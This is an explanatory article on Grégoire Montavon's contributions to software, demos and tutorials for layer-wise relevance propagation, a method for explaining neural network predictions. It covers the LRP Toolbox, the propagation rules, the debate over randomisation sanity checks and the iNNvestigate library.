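# Grégoire Montavon's work on software and tutorials for layer-wise relevance propagation

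## The method, the website and the first toolbox, 2015 to 2016

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a technique for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the network's score for an answer, such as "this picture shows a rooster", and divides it among the picture's pixels. Each pixel gets a number showing how much it counted for or against the answer. Six researchers, most of them in Berlin, introduced LRP in 2015. They and their colleagues then built a website, demos, tutorials and software to help other people use it.

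Grégoire Montavon, one of the six, works on explainable machine learning and its uses in medicine. He received a master's degree from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in 2009 and a doctorate from the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin in 2013. He is now a professor at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, and leads a research group at the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), according to BIFOLD's profile page *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*. BIFOLD announced that he started at Charité on 1 April 2025. Before that, he was a guest professor at Freie Universität Berlin.

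Montavon helped develop LRP as part of a group he did not lead. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. Sebastian Bach and Alexander Binder are listed as equal contributors, and Montavon, who then worked in TU Berlin's Machine Learning Group, is the third author. Ten years later, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), the Berlin research institute where Bach worked, published a retrospective, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*. It credits a team under Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin and Wojciech Samek of HHI and does not mention Montavon.

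### How the method works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is its activation. Training adjusts the weights on many examples until the network's answers are mostly right. The trained network then turns the pixel values of a new picture, layer by layer, into an output score for each class it was trained to recognize. A high score for "horse" means that the network's answer is "horse", but the score doesn't show which pixels produced it.

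That gap can hide serious faults. In Fraunhofer's *watching computers think* (2017), Samek describes a comparison of two publicly available programs that both recognised horses in photographs. One responded to the horses' bodies. The other responded to copyright marks pointing to the websites of riding and breeding associations, and it achieved a high success rate without having learned what a horse looks like. The researchers found the difference using heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the answer, usually red for evidence in favour and blue for evidence against.

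LRP produces such a heatmap in two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes its prediction as usual while the software records every neuron's activation. The user then picks any class to explain, even one the network didn't favour, and can ask, for example, which parts of a cat picture count towards "dog". The starting relevance is the network's output score for that class before the scores are converted into probabilities. In the backward pass, the software redistributes each neuron's relevance to the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

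One requirement governs the backward pass. The relevance scores in every layer must add up to the same total, the output score. If f(x) is the output score for picture x, and Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the relevance of neuron i in layer l, then

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σₚ Rₚ⁽¹⁾

where layer 1 holds the pixels. Bach and colleagues compare this to a conservation law, and the name conservation has stuck.

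Take a neuron in the middle of the network with a relevance of 4. In the forward pass it had two inputs, of which the first contributed 3 to its weighted sum and the second contributed 1. The simplest propagation rule (the formula by which a neuron divides its relevance) makes each share proportional to the contribution. The first input receives 4 × 3/4 = 3 and the second receives 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the whole 4 has moved down a layer. The shares equal the contributions here only because the numbers are convenient. Had the neuron held a relevance of 8, the same two inputs would have received 6 and 2. In symbols, an input with activation aᵢ and weight wᵢ receives

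Rᵢ = R × aᵢwᵢ / Σₕ aₕwₕ

from a neuron of relevance R. An input that feeds several neurons collects a share from each of them and adds the shares up.

Relevance can also be negative. If the two inputs had contributed 5 and −1, the neuron's relevance of 4 would split into 5 and −1. The second share is negative because that input lowered the neuron's activation.

Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation, and Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in their first pages. Suppose a rule ignores signs and divides relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution. With contributions of 5 and −1, the neuron's relevance of 4 would split into about 3.33 and 0.67. The total is still correct, but the second input, which was evidence against, now appears as evidence in favour. The proportional rule, which keeps the signs, gives useless shares when contributions nearly cancel.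 If they are 2 and −1.9, their sum is only 0.1, and the shares are 80 and −76, which still add up to 4. If they cancel exactly, the formula divides by zero.

For this reason the 2015 paper defines LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, and leaves the choice among them to the user or to future work. It includes several rules that address the division problem, and researchers added more in later years. This freedom is convenient for theorists but a burden for someone who just wants a heatmap, because two people can both apply "LRP" to the same picture and network and get different results. Much of the software and teaching that followed dealt with this difficulty.

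Bach and colleagues applied the method to an image network that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without retraining or altering the network. They report that a modest processor could compute the heatmaps quickly. They also checked that the heatmaps did more than outline strong edges. In a photograph of a table lamp in front of busy wallpaper, the wallpaper received only small scores.

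They acknowledged that because relevance moves down one layer at a time, some of it might reach a dead end in the lower layers and scatter at random. They also acknowledged that they had no analytical justification for making the shares proportional to the contributions, and no clear way to judge a heatmap except by looking at it. As a start, they proposed pixel-flipping, a test that alters the most relevant pixels first and measures how fast the output score falls.

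HHI's 2025 retrospective needs qualification where it calls LRP the first general method for systematically explaining the decisions of neural networks. Writing about their software in 2016, Montavon and his co-authors listed sensitivity maps from 2010 and two later techniques, deconvolution networks and saliency maps, as earlier work on the problem. Sensitivity and saliency maps measure how strongly the score would react to a small change in each pixel, while LRP measures how much of the present score each pixel accounts for.

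### heatmapping.org and its demos

The method's public website is heatmapping.org, where Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin collect the papers and software from their joint project on understanding the predictions of machine learning models. The front page links to demos, downloadable code, slides from conference tutorials and several dozen papers, which range from the theory of propagation rules to applications in pathology, gait analysis and the history of science. Montavon wrote a coding tutorial for the site, and TU Berlin keeps a copy of it. In it, he refers readers who want finished software to the software section and those who would rather not install anything to the demos.

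The site's community, in a loose sense, consists of the co-authors whose papers it collects, the audiences at their tutorials, and whoever downloads the code. The site has no visible membership, forum or mailing list. Montavon's name appears throughout the list of papers, but less often under software. He co-wrote two of the five software papers there, the LRP Toolbox of 2016 and the later package iNNvestigate.

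Three demos let a visitor try LRP in a browser. The simplest uses a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The visitor draws a digit and the heatmap appears in real time.

HHI built a version of this demo for phaeno, a science centre in Wolfsburg, which describes it in the exhibit text *Digit Recognition*. A bar diagram shows the probability of each digit, and a heatmap marks the strokes that mattered. Visitors can slowly turn a 3 into an 8 and watch both displays change. If they draw a letter, the network still classifies it as a digit because it was trained only on digits, so visitors learn that a network can give a result even when the input fits none of its categories. At the same exhibition, Fraunhofer HHI (2019) presented a face demo in which a network estimated age and gender and LRP traced the parts of the image behind the estimate.

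The image demo on heatmapping.org is more complex. It runs a network in Caffe, a deep learning framework that was popular at the time, and visitors can make heatmaps for their own pictures. They can also change the propagation rule by typing in parameters, to see that the explanation depends on the rule as well as the network.

Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues (2021) give the only outside assessment of the demo among these sources. In *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models*, they call it "very simple" and point out that users could not customise models, assign different rules to different groups of layers or compare the results side by side. They had a reason to emphasise these gaps, because they were presenting their own tool that filled them. Still, the gaps did limit the demo's use for research, and it was better suited to a first lesson.

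In the text demo, a network sorts a document into a subject category and LRP assigns relevance to the words. A separate web application, *classify me! why?*, works on the same principle. The user pastes in a paragraph from a scientific paper about cancer, and the program predicts the type of cancer, or the section of the paper that the paragraph came from, and highlights the words that most influenced the prediction. Text heatmaps may be the easiest kind for a newcomer to judge, because a reader can tell at once whether a highlighted word relates to the topic.

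The demos run on a server at HHI, whose front page, *Explainable AI Demos*, still listed all three in November 2025. It also listed a fourth, which answers a visitor's question about an image and shows the relevant parts. In June 2026 the institute still invited readers to try the demos on its page about the method, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. This is good evidence that HHI means to keep the demos available, but weaker evidence that each one still computes heatmaps. The demos' front page credits no individual with building them, so Montavon's part in them is unknown. The collection on heatmapping.org is more clearly out of date. Its newest papers date from 2024, its newest tutorials from 2021, and its list of events stops in July 2019.

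### The LRP Toolbox

Researchers needed code to explain their own networks, because a demo only explains a network that somebody else has chosen. The group supplied it with *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016). Lapuschkin, the first author, was named Sebastian Bach on the 2015 paper. Montavon is again third, this time of five authors, and the paper has no statement of who did what. The working version of the code was in Lapuschkin's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and official releases appeared on heatmapping.org.

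The toolbox implemented LRP in Matlab, in Python and as an extension to Caffe, to serve two kinds of user. Caffe came with a public library of trained networks, the Model Zoo, so a user could explain a serious image classifier without training anything. The Caffe version worked out of the box with the reference model from the Berkeley group behind Caffe, Google's GoogLeNet, and a family of image networks from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. But Caffe is written in C++, which many scientists do not program in, so it was poorly suited to experimenting with the rules.

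Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote the Matlab and Python versions for experimenting. They made the code readable and called it a "playing field" for getting to know the algorithm. Students already learned both languages at university, and both versions needed fewer external libraries, which helped people who could not install software freely on their machines. They ran on Linux, Windows and Mac, whereas Caffe had only just become available for Windows through unofficial ports. But the paper's abstract describes them as stand-alone implementations for fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The strongest image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, and the ready-made implementation for those was the Caffe version.

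The toolbox could read and write models and data as plain text, Matlab .mat files or .npy files, the format used by Python's numerical library NumPy. It was released under the two-clause FreeBSD licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice is kept. Sebastian Bach and his co-authors on the 2015 paper had separately applied for a patent on assigning relevance scores in neural networks.

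The Matlab or Python demonstration ran with two typed commands, but the Caffe version took more work. It required a configuration file, a path prefix and a text file with one line per image, giving the image's location and the number of the class to explain. To find out why the network had classified an image as a rooster, a user had to look up the number of the rooster class and enter it by hand. The Caffe code was also a modified copy of the framework as it stood on 3 October 2015, so users would not automatically get later improvements to Caffe.

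The toolbox also left users with the harder decision of which LRP rule to use. Lapuschkin and colleagues repeat that LRP is a principle with more than one solution, and they present easy modification of the rules as an advantage of the Matlab and Python code. This helped users who already knew which rule suited which network. The manual explained the algorithm and how to read the results, but anyone whose convolutional network was not in Caffe had to convert it first or program the backward pass themselves.

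## Teaching people to use and program the method, 2016 to 2019

Users of the toolbox had to choose a propagation rule themselves, and beginners had little guidance. Montavon and his colleagues addressed this in conference tutorials, a tutorial paper and a coding exercise on TU Berlin's GitLab server. In 2017 they suggested starting with one rule for all the hidden layers, which lie between a network's input and output, but by 2019 they recommended different rules at different depths.

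### The conference tutorials

The series began on 5 March 2017 in New Orleans at ICASSP, a large signal-processing conference. The event list kept by Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin does not give the speakers for that tutorial, but Montavon is the first author of the paper that resulted from it.

On 18 June 2018, Montavon taught part of a tutorial at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in Salt Lake City. The timetable in *Tutorial on Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models in Computer Vision* (Samek, Montavon and Müller, 2018) lists him as teaching the 45-minute session on techniques. Müller opened and closed the morning, and Samek taught the applications.

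The slides include an example of how heatmaps can be useful. A network that classified sports videos put much of its relevance at the borders of each clip, suggesting that the clips covered too little footage. The researchers played the videos in fast forward, and the network's accuracy rose without retraining.

Fraunhofer HHI (2018) announced the CVPR tutorial as Samek's, along with two more that autumn, at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in Granada and the image processing conference ICIP in Athens. The announcement doesn't mention Montavon, although he also taught at CVPR, so we can't tell from it whether he took part in the other two. Samek alone gave the talk *Meta-Explanations, Interpretable Clustering & Other Recent Developments* at a 2019 computer vision workshop.

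### The advice in the 2018 paper

*Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) is a 15-page introduction based on the ICASSP tutorial. The first half surveys several techniques and the second half covers LRP. The authors admit that the selection leans towards their own view of the field.

Montavon and colleagues compare the techniques on a network trained on the MNIST digits. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the square of the slope (how steeply the output score changes with that pixel) and gives scattered heatmaps. Simple Taylor decomposition multiplies the slope by the pixel's value. Its heatmaps are more complete, but 38% of the relevance is negative, far more than the share of pixels that actually count against the answer. The researchers attribute the excess to the method's implicit comparison with an almost empty input,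 which is too unlike the digit.

For LRP they used the αβ-rule, which divides α times a neuron's relevance among the inputs that raised its activation, and −β times the relevance among those that lowered it. Conservation requires α − β = 1. For a neuron with a relevance of 4 and input contributions of 5 and −1, α = 1 gives shares of 4 and 0, while α = 2 gives 8 and −4.

On the digits, α = 1 produced no negative relevance. With α = 2, 5% of the relevance was negative, and it fell in sensible places such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With α = 3, the negative share rose to 30% and its placement looked random. The best setting here was α = 2, but α = 1 was more stable on GoogLeNet, a much deeper network.

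They advised users to start with α = 1 in every hidden layer and a special rule for the pixels. Users who needed negative relevance, or whose heatmaps were too diffuse, should switch to α = 2. Those still in doubt should try more rules, possibly with different settings in each layer, and choose by a quality test.

People who were still designing a network could make it easier to explain:

- Use few fully connected layers, because relevance can lose its connection to the predicted class as it passes through them. Train them with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.
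- Combine neighbouring activations by adding them up (sum-pooling), because the rule for dividing relevance is then unambiguous.
- Keep biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, at zero or below. Fewer neurons are then active, and the relevance goes to fewer places.

This advice is of little use to someone who has to explain an existing network, but they can still make noisy heatmaps cleaner without redesigning it. The user shifts the image by a few pixels in various directions, computes a heatmap for each version, shifts the heatmaps back and averages them. On a fully connected digit network, using 25 versions with shifts of up to two pixels gave much cleaner heatmaps. Larger shifts can produce images unlike any the network was trained on.

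LRP also requires little computation. Including the prediction itself, LRP with α = 1 takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. This rises to five times with general α and β, and seven times for the pixel rule. Using the 25 shifted images multiplies these amounts by 25.

The quality test they describe in most detail is pixel-flipping, which removes features from the image in the order the heatmap ranks them. A fast fall in the output score means that the heatmap found features the network depends on. On MNIST, Montavon and colleagues blacked out patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and LRP with α = 2 did best. In a digit example in the CVPR slides, where a higher score is better, LRP scored only slightly above sensitivity analysis (0.722 against 0.691), while a random order scored 0.523. The result also depends on how the features are removed, because a network may behave erratically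 on an image full of black squares.

The paper's best argument for heatmaps is again the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older and simpler design than a deep network, and it was about as accurate on horses as the deep network it was compared with. Test scores couldn't reveal the fault because the test photographs carried the same tags. Once a heatmap has exposed such a fault, developers can remove the tags, or add them to pictures of other classes, and retrain the model.

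### Programming LRP in four steps

The paper sends readers who want sample code to heatmapping.org. Montavon's *Tutorial: Implementing Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) first appeared there on 14 July 2016 and received its last update on 17 September 2019. That was a week after the publisher put a companion chapter online, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019). The updated tutorial implements the chapter's rules, most of which are versions of one formula:

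Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ) / (ε + Σₕ aₕ ρ(wₕₖ)) ] Rₖ

Here j is a neuron in the lower layer, k is a neuron in the layer above, aⱼ is an activation and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k. The inner sum runs over all the inputs of k, including its bias. The function ρ may alter the weights, and ε is a small number added to the denominator. The choice of ρ and ε determines the rule:

- **LRP-0** leaves the weights alone and sets ε to zero. This is the proportional rule from 2015.
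- **LRP-ε** leaves the weights alone but uses a larger ε.
- **LRP-γ** adds γ times each positive weight to itself, which favours positive contributions. As γ grows, it approaches a rule that uses positive weights only. For hidden layers, that is the αβ-rule with α = 1.

The code computes the formula in four steps:

1. zₖ = ε + Σⱼ aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ)
2. sₖ = Rₖ / zₖ
3. cⱼ = Σₖ ρ(wⱼₖ) sₖ
4. Rⱼ = aⱼ cⱼ

In this example, two inputs with activations 1 and 2 feed two neurons without biases. The weights into the first neuron are 3 and −1, and both weights into the second are 1. The neurons' relevances are 1 and 3, respectively.

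Under LRP-0, step 1 gives z = (3 − 2, 1 + 2) = (1, 3). Step 2 divides the relevances by these numbers and gives s = (1, 1). In step 3, the first input gets c = 3 + 1 = 4 and the second gets c = −1 + 1 = 0. Step 4 multiplies these values by the activations to give relevances of 4 and 0. The second input gets zero relevance because it lowered one neuron as much as it raised the other.

Other rules divide the same relevance differently:

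| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Positive weights only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weights, so the second input's negative effect counts for less, and using only positive weights removes it entirely. LRP-ε loses 1.25 of the total relevance. The first neuron, whose inputs nearly cancelled, passes on half of its relevance, while the second passes on three quarters.

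This loss is deliberate. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later chapter that Montavon wrote with Samek, Arras and others, explains that ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. Biases also absorb some relevance, so conservation is only approximate in practice.

For a fully connected network, the four steps take a few lines of matrix arithmetic. Convolutional layers are harder to program by hand, so for these the tutorial uses PyTorch, a deep learning library that computes slopes automatically. If s stays fixed, cⱼ is the slope of Σₖ zₖsₖ with respect to aⱼ. In the example, z₁ = 3a₁ − a₂ and z₂ = a₁ + a₂. Since both values of s are 1, the sum is 4a₁ + 0a₂. Its slopes are 4 and 0, which are the values of c from step 3.

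In PyTorch, `(z*s).sum().backward()` computes these slopes and `A[l].grad` retrieves them. Every deep learning library needs such a function for training, so programmers can reuse it for LRP without writing a backward pass for each kind of layer.

Pixels need their own rule because, unlike the activations in hidden layers, their values can be negative. If l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values, the zᴮ-rule replaces the contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ with

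aᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ is the same for negative weights. The result measures how far the pixel is from the value that would suit the neuron least, so a dark pixel can count as evidence too. In the tutorial's heatmap of a 3, two red bars appear on the empty background beside the digit, where extra strokes would turn it into an 8.

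The chapter also lists the flat rule and the w²-rule. The flat rule gives every input an equal share of relevance, which makes a heatmap coarser. The w²-rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and suits inputs whose values have no fixed limits.

### From one rule to several

In 2017, Montavon and four co-authors published deep Taylor decomposition, the theory used to justify that year's default. A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at a reference point. If the reference point is a root point, where the function is zero, each input's share of the output is its slope times its distance from the root point. This works poorly for a whole deep network because good root points are hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time, treating its relevance as its activation times a roughly constant factor.

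The first neuron in the example shows how this produces a rule. Its relevance is 3a₁ − a₂, which equals 1 at the inputs (1, 2). Reducing only the input that excites the neuron brings the relevance to zero at (2/3, 2). The first input changes by 1/3 and has a slope of 3, so its share is 1. The second input doesn't change, so its share is 0. The rule that uses only positive weights gives the same shares. With the root point at (0, 0), the shares are 3 and −2, the same as under LRP-0.

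Samek, Arras and colleagues use this link to explain why different rules suit different depths. LRP-0 compares each neuron's inputs with zero, which is far from the actual data. This matters little in the top few layers but produces noisy heatmaps in a deep network. LRP-ε moves the root point closer to the data and removes weak contributions. In the lower convolutional layers, the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate, so LRP-γ favours positive contributions and lets relevance spread over groups of pixels.

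The coding tutorial applies this to VGG-16, a well-known image network, and a photograph of a castle. The network gives "castle" a score of 11.0, ahead of "church" at 9.5 and "monastery" at 9.4. Montavon uses these settings, in which the layer numbers also count pooling and activation steps:

| Part of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer 31 and above (fully connected) | LRP-0 |
| Layers 17 to 30 | LRP-ε, with ε a quarter of the typical size of z |
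| Layers 1 to 16 | LRP-γ, with γ = 0.25 |
| Pixels | zᴮ-rule |

In the backward pass, average pooling replaces max-pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each group. The heatmap shows the castle's outline in red, and a traffic sign and a nearby roof in blue. The tutorial doesn't explain why γ should be 0.25 or why the rule should change at layer 17. The settings have still spread as a preset, and a software package listed on Ecosyste.ms uses them in its demonstration.

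By then other researchers had also been mixing rules, mainly because the heatmaps looked better. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), which Montavon did not co-write, tested this practice quantitatively. The researchers used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They first confirmed that the networks relied mainly on the objects by showing that hiding the object lowered the score more than hiding the background. They then measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box, and used a second measure that gave extra weight to small objects.

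Their mixture used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers and, in some versions, the flat rule at the input. On about 10,000 images from the Pascal VOC collection, the version with α = 2 and the flat rule put 53% of the relevance inside the boxes. Using a single rule throughout gave 48% for LRP-0, 45% for the αβ-rule with α = 2 and 40% for the αβ-rule with α = 1.

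On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the results were closer. The same mixture put 71.4% inside the boxes, and guided backpropagation, a rival method, put 71.0% there. The mixture with α = 1 reached 69.0%, slightly less than the 69.9% for α = 1 used throughout. The clear gain was on small objects, where the box covered at most a quarter of the image. On these, the best mixture scored 40%, against 31% for both guided backpropagation and α = 1 throughout.

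Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe their mixture as consistently better, but whether it is better on ImageNet depends on the version and the measure. This kind of test also scores heatmaps on how well they find the object, so a correct heatmap of the copyright-tag classifier would score badly. The results support mixing rules in general, but Kohlbrenner and colleagues didn't test LRP-γ or the castle settings.

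### The dispute over sanity checks

A heatmap should change if the network changes. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a "sanity check": replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the top layer, and compare the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmaps stay the same, they don't depend on what the upper layers learned.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran this check on a range of methods that modify the backward pass, and only DeepLIFT passed. LRP with α = 1, the default in the 2018 paper, was among those that failed. For one photograph, this setting produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

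Sixt and colleagues explain that with α = 1, every share is positive or zero, so passing relevance through many layers averages away the differences. Suppose each neuron in a two-neuron layer passes 2/3 of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 1/3 to the other. After three layers, (1, 0) becomes (14/27, 13/27) and (0, 1) becomes (13/27, 14/27). If the two starting points stand for different classes, their heatmaps hardly differ. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such layers produces the same pattern from any starting point. LRP-0 does not converge in this way because its shares can be negative. They found that α = 2 still converges in practice, and that higher values avoid convergence but make the heatmaps noisy.

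Montavon and five colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at CVPR in 2023. They began by showing that LRP and guided backpropagation, which did poorly on the sanity check, clearly beat several slope-based methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at finding regions whose blurring lowered the network's score.

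They blame the check, which gives heatmaps a higher score the more they differ before and after the weights change. Two patterns of random noise are almost perfectly dissimilar, so a noisy method can score well without explaining anything. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass should stay irrelevant however the upper layers change. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still strongly correlated, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

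Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They would keep the check for this as a pass-or-fail test but stop using it to rank methods.

This is a good answer to the rankings, but it doesn't answer the mathematical objection. The cat and spaniel heatmaps came from an ordinary trained network, without randomised weights. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had seen the same weakness a year earlier, when using the αβ-rule throughout the network gave similar heatmaps for a cat and a dog. The 2018 default is therefore a poor choice for finding out why a network chose one class over another. Mixing rules helps, because LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output keeps the classes distinct at first, but Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence with a mixture on ResNet-50, a deeper network.

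The positive-weights rule is still used in such mixtures. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures* (2026) applies it to the convolutional layers of VGG-16, with the flat rule at the input and LRP-ε everywhere else.

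## iNNvestigate, one interface for many explanation methods, from 2018

Few researchers could check which heatmaps were best, because running the competing methods side by side took a lot of work. The inventors of LIME, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM had each released their own code for different frameworks, and some methods had no reference implementation. In *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (August 2018), Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues presented a Python library that offered nine methods through one interface. They argued that theory could not yet settle which method was best, so researchers had to compare them in practice.

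Maximilian Alber of TU Berlin led the work and hosts the code in his GitHub account. Montavon is the sixth of ten authors and not one of the five corresponding authors, who are Alber, Lapuschkin, Müller, Samek and Pieter-Jan Kindermans. The ecosyste.ms page *innvestigate* counts 950 commits (saved changes to the code) by 20 contributors. Alber made about 390 and Lapuschkin 218, while Montavon is not on the list. Commits don't record advice or theory, and the library includes two methods he helped develop, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, but nothing suggests that he wrote much of the code.

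The journal version, *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2019 (volume 20, article 93, pages 1 to 8). It differs little from the preprint. The authors cited more competing software and replaced the MIT licence with the similarly permissive two-clause BSD licence.

### A session with the library

The user starts with a trained network built in Keras, a Python library for neural networks. They remove the network's last step, which turns scores into probabilities, and then need only three calls:

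```python
analyzer = innvestigate.create_analyzer("pattern.net", model)
analyzer.fit(X_train)
analysis = analyzer.analyze(X_test)
```

The first call creates an analyzer, an object that applies one explanation method to one trained model. iNNvestigate's documentation describes checks that stop the user if the method cannot handle the network. By default, the analyzer explains the output neuron with the highest activation, but the user can choose another.

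The second call, `fit`, passes training data to the methods that need it, such as PatternNet. It does nothing for the other methods, so the user can leave it out. The third call runs the method on new inputs and returns an array of the same shape as the input. For a colour photograph, the array has three numbers per pixel, which the user adds up and plots as a heatmap.

To try another method, the user changes the method name in the first call. The LRP Toolbox needed a configuration file describing the network. iNNvestigate works directly on the network in memory, so one program can run several methods in a row.

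The library's README groups the methods by what their results describe:

| Family | What the result describes | Methods in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | How the score reacts to small changes in the input | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Signal | What in the input activated the neuron | DeConvNet, Guided Backprop, PatternNet |
| Attribution | How much each feature contributed to the score | Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, deep Taylor decomposition, LRP, PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT |

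Two more analyzers return the input itself and random noise, which are useful as controls.

Alber and colleagues demonstrated the library on six kinds of image network: VGG16, InceptionV3, ResNet50, InceptionResNetV2, DenseNet and NASNet. One figure shows ten analyzers applied to four networks' classifications of a baseball photograph. All four networks recognised the baseball, with probabilities from 0.44 to 0.94. Some spaces in the figure are blank because the method could not handle the network.

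### One backward pass for every method

Alber (2019) explains in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* how the library can support many methods with little code. Some methods only need to run the network repeatedly on altered inputs, which makes them easy to program but slow. In Alber's examples, Integrated Gradients takes 32 runs for one image and LIME takes 1,000. Methods like LRP send values backward through the network, usually only once, but the program has to know what every layer does.

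Most of the work in such a backward pass is the same for every method. Modern networks branch and merge, so the library treats a network as a graph of layers. It orders the layers so that each comes after the layers that feed it, then works through them from last to first. If a layer feeds two later layers, the library adds the two values that come back.

To add a method, a developer only has to write mappings, which define how values pass back through a layer, and conditions, which define where each mapping applies. Layers without a mapping use the ordinary gradient.

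A small change of mapping can turn one method into another. Take three neurons that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two were active in the forward pass, and the third was inactive because its weighted sum was negative. The backward pass brings them 2, −1 and 3, respectively, and they pass on these values:

| Method | Active, receives 2 | Active, receives −1 | Inactive, receives 3 |
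|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| DeConvNet | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided Backprop | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient blocks whatever reaches an inactive neuron. DeConvNet blocks negative values instead, and Guided Backprop blocks both. Alber programmed Guided Backprop by writing one short mapping and applying it to every layer with a ReLU.

Alber mixes LRP rules in a few lines of code by registering LRP-ε for fully connected layers and the αβ-rule with α = 1 for convolutional layers. Alber's first version of the positive-weights rule worked only for two-dimensional convolutions. Rewriting it to use automatic differentiation, the technique in Montavon's coding tutorial, made it work for every kind of convolution.

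Developers can also wrap an existing analyzer to add a feature. One wrapper makes copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages the resulting explanations. Applying it to the gradient analyzer gives SmoothGrad, and it can smooth other methods too.

Alber compared the speed of iNNvestigate and the LRP Toolbox's Caffe version, using VGG16 and 512 images. iNNvestigate was up to 29 times faster on the same processor. With a graphics card it was up to 510 times faster, although the toolbox ran without one. iNNvestigate took up to three times as long to set up, but its faster runs made up for this after a few images.

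*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which presents a package for the programming language R, reports nearly identical results from innsight, iNNvestigate and four other Python packages, which is outside support for iNNvestigate's accuracy. innsight was generally faster than the packages based on Keras, even though it could not use a GPU.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

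The library also contained the first reference implementation of two methods that grew out of a criticism of LRP. Kindermans, Alber and five colleagues, not including Montavon, introduced the methods in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). The paper showed that DeConvNet, Guided Backprop and LRP do not give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model, the simplest kind of neural network.

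Suppose a model has two inputs. The first contains a signal of 5 plus a disturbance of 2, so its value is 7. The second contains only the disturbance, so its value is 2. The model recovers the signal by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1 and its output is 5. LRP-0 assigns 7 to the first input and −2 to the second, although the second contains no signal.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution learn from data how each input varies with the neuron's output. If the disturbance is unrelated to the signal, only the first input varies with the output, and the learned pattern is (1, 0). PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the pattern and the output, so the first input receives 5 and the second receives 0. PatternNet replaces the weights with the pattern in the backward pass to reconstruct the signal.

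Whether 5 and 0 is the better answer depends on the question. It shows where the signal was, while the LRP result, 7 and −2, shows how the model used its inputs. A developer who wants to know whether a model uses a certain input at all might prefer the LRP result, because the −2 shows that this model does use the second input.

Alber and colleagues report that their software took less than an hour on one GPU to learn patterns from ImageNet for every neuron of a large network, a step that could have made the methods impractical.

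### Comparing the results

To compare heatmaps by more than appearance, users can run perturbation analysis, the library's name for pixel-flipping. According to iNNvestigate's documentation, the software by default divides the image into 9-by-9-pixel regions and ranks them by average relevance. Users can also choose to recompute the heatmap after each step, since the ranking may change when part of the image is removed.

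Alber considers such a test necessary because experts who judge heatmaps by eye may favour those that confirm what they already believe. A heatmap can also depend on the method's settings. Integrated Gradients, for example, compares the image with a reference image, and changing the reference from black to grey or white changed the heatmap considerably, although none of the three contains any information.

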